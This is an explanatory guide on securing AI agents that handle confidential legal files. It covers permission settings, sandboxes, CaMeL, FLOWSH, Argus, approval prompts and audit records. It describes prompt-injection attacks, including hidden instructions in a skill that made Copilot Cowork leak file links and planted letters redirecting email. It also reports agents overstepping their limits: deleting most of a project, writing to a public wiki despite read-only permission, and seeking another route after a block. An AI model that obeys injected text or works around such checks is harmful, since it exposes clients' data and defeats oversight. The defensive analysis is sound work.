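Anthropic suggests creating a dedicated working folder for Claude instead of granting broad access. How firmly this limit holds depends on how the assistant opens files. Harnesses usually supply built-in tools for reading, writing and searching, which run in the harness's own code, so the harness can check each file's location first. Most harnesses also give the model a shell, which runs any command the model writes and isn't covered by the rules on built-in tools. Many harnesses therefore filter shell commands by comparing the text of each one with a list of patterns, then allowing it, refusing it or asking the user. Some can also run commands in a sandbox.

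Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding harnesses.

| Harness | Built-in tools inside the project folder | Built-in tools outside it | Default filter rules | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | 120 | On |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
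| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On |
| Copilot in VS Code | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Off unless the user turns it on |

When a lawyer opens a matter folder in Codex, OpenCode or Cursor, the tool can change any file in it without asking for approval. Cursor's built-in tools can also do this to files outside the folder. Of the three products, only Codex and Cursor run commands in a sandbox by default, and both offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Suppliers change such settings, so an office should check those in the version it has installed.

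### A command's wording and its effect

Guardrails failed in 147 of the 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 77 of them, rules on built-in tools did not cover what the agent did through the shell. In 52, a filter misjudged a command, and in 41 a sandbox did not suit the task. Some reports involved more than one of these failures.

A filter checks a command's wording, which is a poor guide to its effect. Many different commands can delete the same file, so no list of forbidden wordings is complete. A command that runs a set-up script also looks the same whether the script installs a program or erases a folder. A rule that restricts effects, like the file rules in YoloFS, would stop any program from changing the matter folder, whichever command started it.

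Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova add in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) that rules based on a command's wording don't match how people think. A user wants to let Claude change anything in one folder, but is instead asked to approve or reject a long command. They also cite a fault in Claude Code in March 2026 that let some commands past its permission rules. Filters are worth leaving on because they catch ordinary slips, but they give little assurance that a signed contract is safe. If the assistant runs on the office's computer, a stronger option is to give it a separate user account with read-only access to the matter folder.

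### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A sandbox limits what an agent can affect, but someone has to set those limits before the work starts. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as running a program's tests, while still letting the agent delete any file inside the sandbox that it has permission to write. Users are inclined to turn the sandbox off when the harness keeps offering to rerun blocked commands. Rigid permissions of all kinds contributed to 130 of the reports. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

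A list of permitted network addresses has a similar weakness, because it doesn't control what a program sends to those addresses or who can collect it. In the Cowork file theft, the permitted address was Anthropic's own, and the attacker had an account there. In his 2023 proposal for a safer assistant, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison had already written that users must be able to trust every service an agent may contact not to pass data on to third parties.

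An automation that can read a website can also send it data. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a web address can itself contain confidential text, which the server can store when it receives the request. The paper mentions OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents. A fixed list of allowed sites is insecure if it includes such a site, but may block the task if it leaves the site out. Email raises the same problem, because an injected instruction can send sensitive data in a plausible message if the sandbox permits email (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

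Cowork's network limits don't apply to web search, web fetch or MCP connectors. Anthropic counts its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, as a connector. Web fetch can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can turn off web search and Claude in Chrome for the whole organisation. A law office that needs only summaries of local files can turn both off without losing anything it needs.

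### A planner that never reads the documents

Access limits apply equally to an email the lawyer wanted and one prompted by a letter. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that at every tool call, a system should check whose authority the agent is using, where the content that led to the call came from, and whether that content is entitled to trigger it.

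Willison's 2023 design uses two models to keep document text from choosing actions. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If the lawyer asks for a summary of the latest letter, the system handles the request as follows.

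1. The controller gives the lawyer's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the letter and store it under a name, such as LETTER.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of LETTER. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as SUMMARY.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display SUMMARY. It has seen only the two names.

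A hidden instruction in the letter can corrupt the summary, but it can't lead to a tool call, because the model that reads it has no tools. Willison lets the privileged model see an answer from the quarantined model only if the software can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. He has since described a simpler pattern that relies on such answers. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant, and the system then sends the relevant files. A hidden instruction could still cause a hostile letter to be included, but it couldn't determine the recipient.

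Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuades the user to copy private data into a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more basic flaw, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Text planted in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address, and the system then sends the document to the attacker.

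### "Email the summary to counsel" in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind proposed CaMeL in 2025 to fix this. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any documents. A custom interpreter (software that runs the program line by line) attaches labels to every piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, one recording where a value came from and the other recording who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and the labels on its inputs against a rule.

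Suppose the lawyer asks the assistant to summarise the matter folder and email the summary to counsel, the barrister the firm has instructed. A plan for this could have four steps.

1. Read the files in the matter folder.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise them.
3. Look up counsel's address in the office's contact list, which only staff can edit.
4. Email the summary to that address.

The files include the opposing solicitor's letters, so they are labelled untrusted, and the summary inherits this label. The address comes from a trusted list. At step 4, the interpreter checks that the recipient is trusted and may read the summary, then sends the email.

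Suppose one letter states that counsel has changed chambers and gives a new address. The quarantined model may mention the new address in the summary, but the letter cannot change the recipient, because the plan is already fixed and takes the address from the contact list.

If counsel isn't in the contact list and the plan has to look for an address in the folder, the letter can determine which address the quarantined model returns. But that address carries the folder's untrusted label, so the interpreter blocks the email or requires the lawyer's approval first. It would do the same if counsel really had moved, because the label records only where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The lawyer should therefore confirm the address by phone, using a number from the office's own records.

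CaMeL doesn't protect the content of the summary. A letter could still make the quarantined model leave out a deadline, and counsel would receive the faulty summary from a trusted sender. Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules, which its developers acknowledge is a burden on users. But the separation could help an office with confidential files. The privileged model receives only the lawyer's request, so the office could use an online model for planning and run the quarantined model on its own computer, as Willison notes.

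### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels come from an older method, information-flow control, which tracks data through a system and checks each use of the data against its restrictions. Kim and colleagues describe two basic rules for agents. Under the integrity rule, an agent may take an action only if everything that influenced the decision came from trusted sources. Under the confidentiality rule, it may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

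When a system combines data, the result carries the restrictions of all its sources. Suppose the lawyer, counsel and the client may read an internal memo (*m*), the opposing solicitor may also read a letter (*l*), and only the lawyer, counsel and an expert witness may read the expert's draft report (*r*). The permitted readers of a summary (*s*) of all three are the people on every list:

$$R(s) = R(m) \cap R(l) \cap R(r) = \{\text{lawyer}, \text{counsel}\}$$

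The assistant can email this summary to counsel but not to the client, who is permitted to read only two of its three sources. The rule also stops the assistant from emailing it to the opposing solicitor, who is not permitted to read the memo. A list of trusted contacts could miss this case, because the solicitor may well be in the office's contacts.

Kim and colleagues built FLOWSH, a shell that applies these rules to commands. Nobody can reliably predict a command's effects from its text, so FLOWSH observes the command as it runs. It records every file the command opens and every server it contacts, and combines their labels:

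$$\ell_{\text{command}} = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{f}\ell(f) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{e}\ell(e)$$

The first term is the label of what the agent has already read. The variable *f* ranges over the files, and *e* ranges over the servers. The symbol ⊔ combines labels into one that keeps all their restrictions. FLOWSH checks each network request before it leaves the computer. It stages file changes until the command ends, then either applies them or asks the user. Any file the command writes keeps the combined label, so the restrictions still apply in later sessions.

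Unlike CaMeL, FLOWSH lets the agent read documents before choosing its next step. A letter can therefore mislead the agent, so FLOWSH protects the user by blocking what the misled agent tries to do. In the researchers' tests, a network request could go ahead if its destination was a permitted reader or if nothing untrusted had influenced the command. The second condition lets a user deliberately send confidential data to someone new, but it also allows data to be sent by mistake. Administrators can remove this condition if they accept more approval requests.

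The test policy also let commands influenced by untrusted content change files in the task folder. A planted instruction could therefore have overwritten a contract there, so the office would still need read-only access or staging.

### The cost in completed tasks

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on 17 office and research tasks, such as managing email and finding related work, running each three times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. In one setting, an ideal approver refused every request that an attack had influenced and allowed the rest. In the other, nobody was available to approve anything. To simulate worst-case attacks, the researchers took over the model's output as soon as the model had read the planted text.

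| Defence | Tasks completed with approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Successful attacks without approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox, modelled on Claude Code's | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files and almost no network | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
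| Labels on the agent, but not inside shell commands | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

With an approver, FLOWSH completed almost as many tasks as the lax sandbox and made far fewer requests. Without one, it completed more tasks than any other defence that stopped every attack, but failed about two in five.

FLOWSH's results depended heavily on the data involved, which the averages don't show. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, with or without an approver. When a task combined untrusted and confidential data, as a matter folder does, it completed 21 of 27 runs with an approver and only 6 of 27 without. Completed runs of this kind needed about 2.5 approvals each, so a law office that uses such a system should expect to approve some actions.

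The results also depend on correct labels, which the researchers set for each task. An office would have to decide who may read each document, and a wrong label could let an attack through. FLOWSH is a Linux prototype. Tasks took 17 to 34% longer and used 17 to 55% more tokens with it than with the lax sandbox.

CaMeL's effect on task completion varies a good deal between tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for an adapted version on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated assistant tasks with planted attacks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own defence. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, found a smaller loss in a different test, where GPT-5.1 completed 77.0% of tasks with CaMeL and 98.4% with no defence.

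Both results come from developers of competing systems, and CaMeL's performance depends on how testers set it up. Its planner writes the program that processes each tool's output before it has seen any output, so it needs a description of the output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Adding them takes modest effort and only has to be done once, but a test without them would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

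Zhou and colleagues tested their system, ELBA, with and without its rules. The agent writes its steps as small programs, which ELBA checks against the rules before and during each run. The researchers staged 735 attacks against each of four models on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, and made any sub-agent that read a planted instruction carry it out. Without the rules, 16 to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and none succeeded once the rules were on. The rules also reduced the share of user tasks completed from between 67 and 76% to between 40 and 48%.

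### Argus and enforcement in the kernel

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the harness, but Argus, which Kashyap and colleagues presented in November 2026, attaches to an existing agent on a Linux computer. It works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file, start another program or use the network. Argus compares these requests, known as system calls, with what the user asked for.

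Argus first captures the user's request and has a model list the files and network addresses mentioned in it, along with what the user wants done to each. Argus then discards any entry that the wording of the request doesn't support. Text in a document can't add to this list, because Argus accepts only what the user supplied through channels such as the keyboard.

Argus lets the agent read files, start programs and change files in its working folder. Argus pauses other actions before they take effect, including sending data over the network, changing files elsewhere and deleting files that existed before the session. If a paused action matches the user's request or an administrator's list, Argus lets it continue. Otherwise, a second model, the auditor, reviews a structured record of the action and must be at least 70% confident to approve it. Argus also marks any program that has read passwords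 or other sensitive files, and a marked program can no longer automatically contact addresses on the administrator's list.

If Argus refuses an action, it stops only the command responsible. The agent sees that the command failed and can try another way to finish the user's task. After ten refusals, Argus ends the session.

Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark called ORBIT, with 126 attack scenarios and 43 ordinary ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

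| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms on ordinary tasks | User tasks completed, without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus running, including attacks that the model itself declined to follow. The average reduction in attack success, 28.6 percentage points, is a better measure of what Argus added. Argus barely reduced task completion, even when it raised false alarms.

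Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole passwords, which look different from normal work in the system calls they make. It did much worse when the planted text was in local files, web pages or search results and led to ordinary-looking actions. For every model except Opus 4.7, between 20% and 47% of those attacks failed. The law office's risk comes mostly from such attacks.

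Argus also can't reliably tell a wanted email from an unwanted one, because it checks which server receives the data, and the office's email goes to the same mail server whoever the recipient is. Changes to files in the working folder go ahead without a pause, so the folder needs its own protection.

Kashyap and colleagues ran CaMeL on ORBIT with GPT-5.1, and 54.8% of attacks failed, compared with 61.1% for Argus. CaMeL's result is far below its perfect score in the SecureClaw test. Only part of the difference comes from the 15 ORBIT scenarios where the attack is in the user's own request, which CaMeL is meant to trust. CaMeL's guarantee depends on which tools its rules cover and how testers connect it to the agent, so a product based on it may not stop every attack.

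### Whether plans must change and models must decide

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan fixed at the start is too brittle for a general-purpose agent. If an online billing service has moved, an agent with a fixed plan may keep calling the old address. An agent repairing software can't know its next step until it sees which test failed. Its permissions may also have to change, because it may need a log file that nobody mentioned. Writing every possibility into the plan isn't practical, and an attacker might influence which branch the agent takes.

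They also argue that fixed rules can be both too strict and too lax. A rule that payments may go only to a recipient the user named would block a request to pay a bill if the payee's details were in an attached invoice. If the user asks to repay Joe for some flowers, the same rule would stop a web page from changing the recipient but not from inflating the amount.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that some security decisions still need a model, because only a model can judge whether a change of plan makes sense for the user's task. They would show the model a short, structured description of the proposed change, and never the raw text of a web page or email, so that it is harder to mislead. They accept that this approach can't completely guarantee security, and aim to make attacks difficult.

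This position paper has no experiments, but other results partly test its claims. The claim about changing plans is convincing for software repair and weaker for routine office work. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or new permissions. CaMeL failed 68 of those 97 tasks in the SecureClaw run, so at least 62 of the failures must have another cause. Xiang and colleagues would reply that AgentDojo is unrealistic because it has too few tasks that require such changes, which is a fair criticism but doesn't explain those failures.

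An agent can also change its plan without a model making the security decisions. ELBA and FLOWSH both let the agent choose its next step after reading documents, and their fixed rules stopped every attack in their tests. The rules also blocked many legitimate actions, so some cases still needed a separate decision, which FLOWSH leaves to the user.

Argus uses a model in that role. Its auditor receives a structured record, much as Xiang and colleagues recommend, but the attacks that depended most on the auditor's judgement were among those Argus stopped least often. This is only limited evidence against their proposal, because the auditor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, and file names and command details in its record could contain an attacker's text. Still, making attacks more expensive may not be enough to protect a law office, because an opponent in a large case may be willing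 to pay for them.

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to reduce the number of such decisions. Agents would draw on a shared store of workflows that have already been designed, tested and subjected to simulated attacks. The paper discusses a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. Rules written from the request alone can't grant access to a linked document that turns out to contain the details, and a hastily written plan may pick an email from the wrong Bob. In one possible workflow, the email program shows a booking button beside recommendations for trusted sites. If planted text misled the model, the button might appear beside the wrong email, but nothing would happen until the user clicked it.

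Nobody has yet shown that such a store would work for many kinds of request. But a law office repeats a few tasks, so it can do something similar on a small scale. It could set up one fixed workflow that reads a matter folder, summarises it and saves a draft addressed using the contact list. The lawyer would decide whether to send the draft and would handle anything unusual, such as a new address for counsel.

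## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A workflow that ends in a saved draft leaves the lawyer with one decision, whether to send it. Most products, however, ask the user to allow or refuse many smaller steps along the way, and each approval prompt takes time and attention. An office should therefore decide in advance which actions are worth an interruption.

### Sorting actions before the assistant starts

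The access inventory already lists what the assistant can read and change. For each entry, the office can answer three questions.

1. Can the office undo the action without the assistant's help? A backup that the assistant can delete doesn't count.
2. Who could see the result? This includes anyone who would receive it indirectly, such as people who share the folder.
3. What data does the action carry? For a file, this depends on what the assistant put into it, whatever its name.

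An action can run without a prompt if the office can undo it, only the lawyer sees the result, and the data stays within the matter. The office should block any action that the task never needs, because a prompt would only give someone a chance to approve it by mistake. All other actions need a person's approval.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorts actions in a similar way, by what they do, how sensitive the data is and whether they affect anyone besides the user. Looking up a bank record, for example, exposes financial data even though it changes nothing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, also consider whether the user can undo an action. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, they recommend that products make this clearer.

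For the law office's assistant, the answers might look like this.

| Action | Can the office undo it? | Who could see the result? | Data it carries | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the matter folder | No | The supplier, if the work runs on its servers | Everything in the folder | Decide once, before connecting the folder |
| Drafting an email or summary | Yes | The lawyer | Anything the assistant has read | Allow, in a separate folder |
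| Renaming files | Yes, with a list of the old names | Everyone who uses the folder | File names | Allow on a copy, then approve the whole list |
| Deleting files | Only from a backup | Everyone who uses the folder | None | Block |
| Emailing inside the firm | No | The recipient, and possibly others | Text, attachments and links | Ask every time |
| Emailing outside the firm | No | Anyone | Text, attachments and links | Block, and let the lawyer send the draft |

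Some suppliers block an action for all users. For example, Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant that works in a user's Microsoft 365 account, cannot delete files in Microsoft's online storage. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes this limit as deliberate.

### Copilot Cowork's messages to the user

Emailing inside the firm needs approval even though no outsider appears to be involved, as a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork shows. Copilot Cowork is a separate product from Anthropic's Cowork, but it does most of its reasoning with Claude models. According to Microsoft's documentation, the assistant would ask for approval before sending an email or a Teams message. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, reports that it sent messages to the user's own account without asking, and that users had no setting to change this.

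In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user added a skill that contained hidden instructions and asked for a recap of the week's work. The assistant sent the user a message that loaded content from an outside server. When the user opened the message, the request to that server included links that let anyone who had them download the user's files. The attack succeeded in all five trials. The assistant's list of completed steps never showed the harmful part of the message, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

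Microsoft does not appear to have published a fix for this exception. PromptArmor attributes the leak to the product's design and suggests that administrators can limit the damage by reducing the number of files each employee can open. They can also block downloads from sensitive sites, although people then can't print those files or open them in the Word app. In June 2026, Microsoft's FAQ still described approval for emails without mentioning the exception.

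A message to the lawyer's own inbox can still expose data to others. Opening it may send data to other servers, and a mail rule may forward it. The exception probably seemed sensible because a message to oneself looks harmless, but an office should exempt these messages only if they can't load outside content and contain no links that would work for a stranger.

### What an approval prompt shows and leaves out

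For an email, Copilot Cowork's approval prompt shows a preview of the message and a "Send" button, plus a risk level if the action is medium-risk or high-risk. A lawyer can use the preview to catch a wrong recipient or a mistake in the text. But the user can also approve several waiting requests at once, or choose "Don't ask again" to skip the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises firms to forbid "Don't ask again" for sending, posting, scheduling meetings and changing or deleting files.

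Coding agents' approval prompts are often harder to judge because they show a command instead of its effect. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 public reports they studied. In one example, Codex asks the user to approve a dense block of code that only replaces one word in a file. A short command, such as one that runs a set-up script, can be equally unclear.

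Even a clear approval prompt usually describes only the next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy complete invoice rows into a report, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the contents aren't. Similarly, the law office's assistant could copy parts of an expert's draft that a client isn't allowed to see into "summary.docx", then ask to send the client that file.

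The researchers asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, using one of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
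| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Spelling out the effect may have helped further, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one in four unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. Users who rarely see an unsafe request may look less closely.

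Good approval prompts also take time to answer. At 33 seconds each, ten a day would take a lawyer five or six minutes, and 300 would take nearly three hours.

### How often people approve

Many users approve every action automatically. This contributed to 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, more than twice as many as uninformative prompts did. The researchers explain that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

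Users who keep approval prompts on approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these figures don't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

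The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a lawyer handling a client's file. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing prompts with automatic screening. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper, argues that requesting approval five hundred times a day can protect a user less than requesting it five times.

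Asking for approval less often may not be enough to make people stricter about what they approve. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those asked about every action approved 40.3% of the out-of-task actions. They approved 35% of requests to permanently delete an old timesheet, 35% of requests to read private messages and 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and asked about the other ten. That group approved 46.1% of the out-of-task actions.

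A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task requests they received. This group blocked 40% of out-of-task actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Participants had nothing real at stake, and some of these actions may have seemed helpful to them. But the study suggests that an "ask" rule mostly postpones the decision while "never" reliably blocks the action, so a law office that never wants its assistant to delete files would be safer with "never".

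People seem to examine larger proposals more closely. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual approval prompts. Some rejections probably concern quality, not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. It is therefore better to ask the lawyer to review a complete list of renamed files or a finished email than to approve every step.

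### Cowork's three approval modes

Anthropic's Cowork lets users choose from three modes. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Auto is becoming the default on individual and Team plans, while Enterprise plans generally start in Manual.

| Mode | Check before an action | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user allows or refuses it | Connector tools set to "Always allow", and anything the user approves without reading |
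| Auto | A model screens it and blocks what it considers unsafe | Most tools set to "Always allow", and anything the model misses |
| Skip | None, except for connector tools set to "Always ask" or "Blocked" | Nearly everything |

If the lawyer has chosen "Always allow" for the tool that sends email, Cowork in Auto mode may send a message without asking anyone or screening it. Cowork makes an exception for tools that a connector marks as destructive, but the connector's developer might not mark the email tool that way. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference, so having approved twenty emails is a poor reason to choose "Always allow".

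Anthropic is gradually adding an "Always ask" setting, which should produce a prompt in every mode. It applies to only one tool, and choosing "Always allow" later, even on a phone, overrides it. The office could use "Always ask" for internal email and "Blocked" for tools that send email outside the firm. If one tool sends both kinds of email, the office should block it. The office should then test these settings with dummy documents.

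Cowork's deletion prompt doesn't cover screen control in any mode, so Claude could delete a contract through a file manager that the lawyer has approved. In Auto mode, the screening model has access to the latest screenshot and might stop the deletion, but it can also miss it.

Refusing one action may not end the attempt, because Claude looks for another way to finish the task when Auto mode blocks something. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Without that option, an office that wants to keep a document private has to block every tool that could send it.

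### Two kinds of screening error

A screening model makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless action, which wastes the user's time, and a false negative when it allows a harmful one. Stricter screening usually means fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Anthropic published both rates for Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. The screening model first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then rechecks anything it flagged.

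| Test set | Error | Quick decision only | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At 0.4%, an assistant that takes 1,000 harmless actions would be stopped about four times. The 17% figure is less certain because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

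In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. If a lawyer asks the agent to "tidy up" a folder, the model might treat this as permission to delete old drafts. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent has read. Text in a letter therefore can't influence the model directly, but the model may also be unable to tell whether an email address came from the contact list or from the letter.

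Some actions never reach the screening model. Claude Code lets the agent edit files in the project folder without screening, because programmers can review those edits with version control. Many matter folders have no version control, so an office should check whether Cowork makes the same exception.

Other tests gave very different results. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. But besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test in which auto mode missed 81% of out-of-bounds actions and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. The tasks, such as clearing out old files, were deliberately ambiguous, and an AI model judged the results with some human checking. The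 test is therefore a good reason to name the exact files and recipients in a request, but not a measure of the everyday error rate.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. For the law office, it can reasonably replace clicking through dozens of routine prompts, but not reading an email before it goes out.

### Whether users can watch for attacks

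Anthropic still tells Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions, though Willison (2026) objected in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that this is unfair to people who don't program. He credited the company with being honest about the risk, but argued that no filter can guarantee that a future attack won't get through. Expert users aren't always vigilant either. Willison admitted that he often runs Claude Code with its permission checks off.

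Anthropic's current guidance is more specific than the line Willison criticised. Anthropic acknowledges that users can't be expected to check every command, and tells them to look for files or websites they didn't mention and for work that goes beyond the request. Experience may help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts that watching an agent can catch mistakes early, but argues that users often can't keep up.

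The evidence mostly supports Willison on deliberate attacks. Most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and Copilot Cowork's list of steps hid the harmful part of the message. During a scheduled task, nobody may be watching. Anthropic's advice is more realistic for mistakes that a lawyer can recognise without technical knowledge, such as a wrong recipient or a document from another client's matter. The office can ask the lawyer to check for those before sending anything, but it should protect against hidden instructions by blocking tools and restricting access.

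## Keeping a record of what the automation did

Blocked tools and careful approvals won't stop every harmful action, so the law office also needs a way to investigate those that occur. Suppose an expert witness phones to say the office emailed her a confidential memo meant for counsel. The office has to find out what the assistant did, whether it broke a rule, and whether the cause was the lawyer's request, a setting, an add-on or a document.

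### Why the actions are hard to reconstruct

When an assistant signs in as the lawyer, its actions are recorded under the lawyer's name. The mail server records that the lawyer sent the memo, and a changed document may list the lawyer as its last editor. Neither record shows whether the lawyer or the assistant did the work.

One request can also produce hundreds of tool calls, and the harmful one may look as routine as the rest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compared ways of searching a log of an agent's actions, using artificial workloads. In searches for safety-rule decisions, every result from structured records was relevant, compared with 1.3% of results from a plain-text search.

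Even when someone can identify what the automation did, they may not be able to find out why. Suppose a sentence in a solicitor's letter prompted it to send an email, and a clerk later replaced the letter with a corrected version. The folder would no longer contain the sentence that prompted the email. Asking the assistant can't replace keeping a record, because agents often fail to detect harm they have caused.

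### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, call a system auditable if it preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct its actions, check them against a rule and assign responsibility. They write an auditor's finding as five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is the verdict on whether it complied with the rule, *r* is whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* is the record's protection against tampering. Each part depends on a different property of the record.

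The record must contain enough detail to reconstruct each action. An entry that reads "email sent, 16:12" omits the recipient, the text and the attachment. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record separately from the share of necessary details recorded for each. A log that lists all 20 of the assistant's relevant actions but only one of the four details needed for each scores 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

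The record must also cover the whole run, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. Suppose the harness blocked the assistant's first attempt to attach the memo, and the assistant then pasted the same text into a message that the lawyer approved. A log of only successful actions would show the approved email but not the blocked attempt before it. Unless the log marks where each phase starts and ends, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a phase never happened or went unrecorded.

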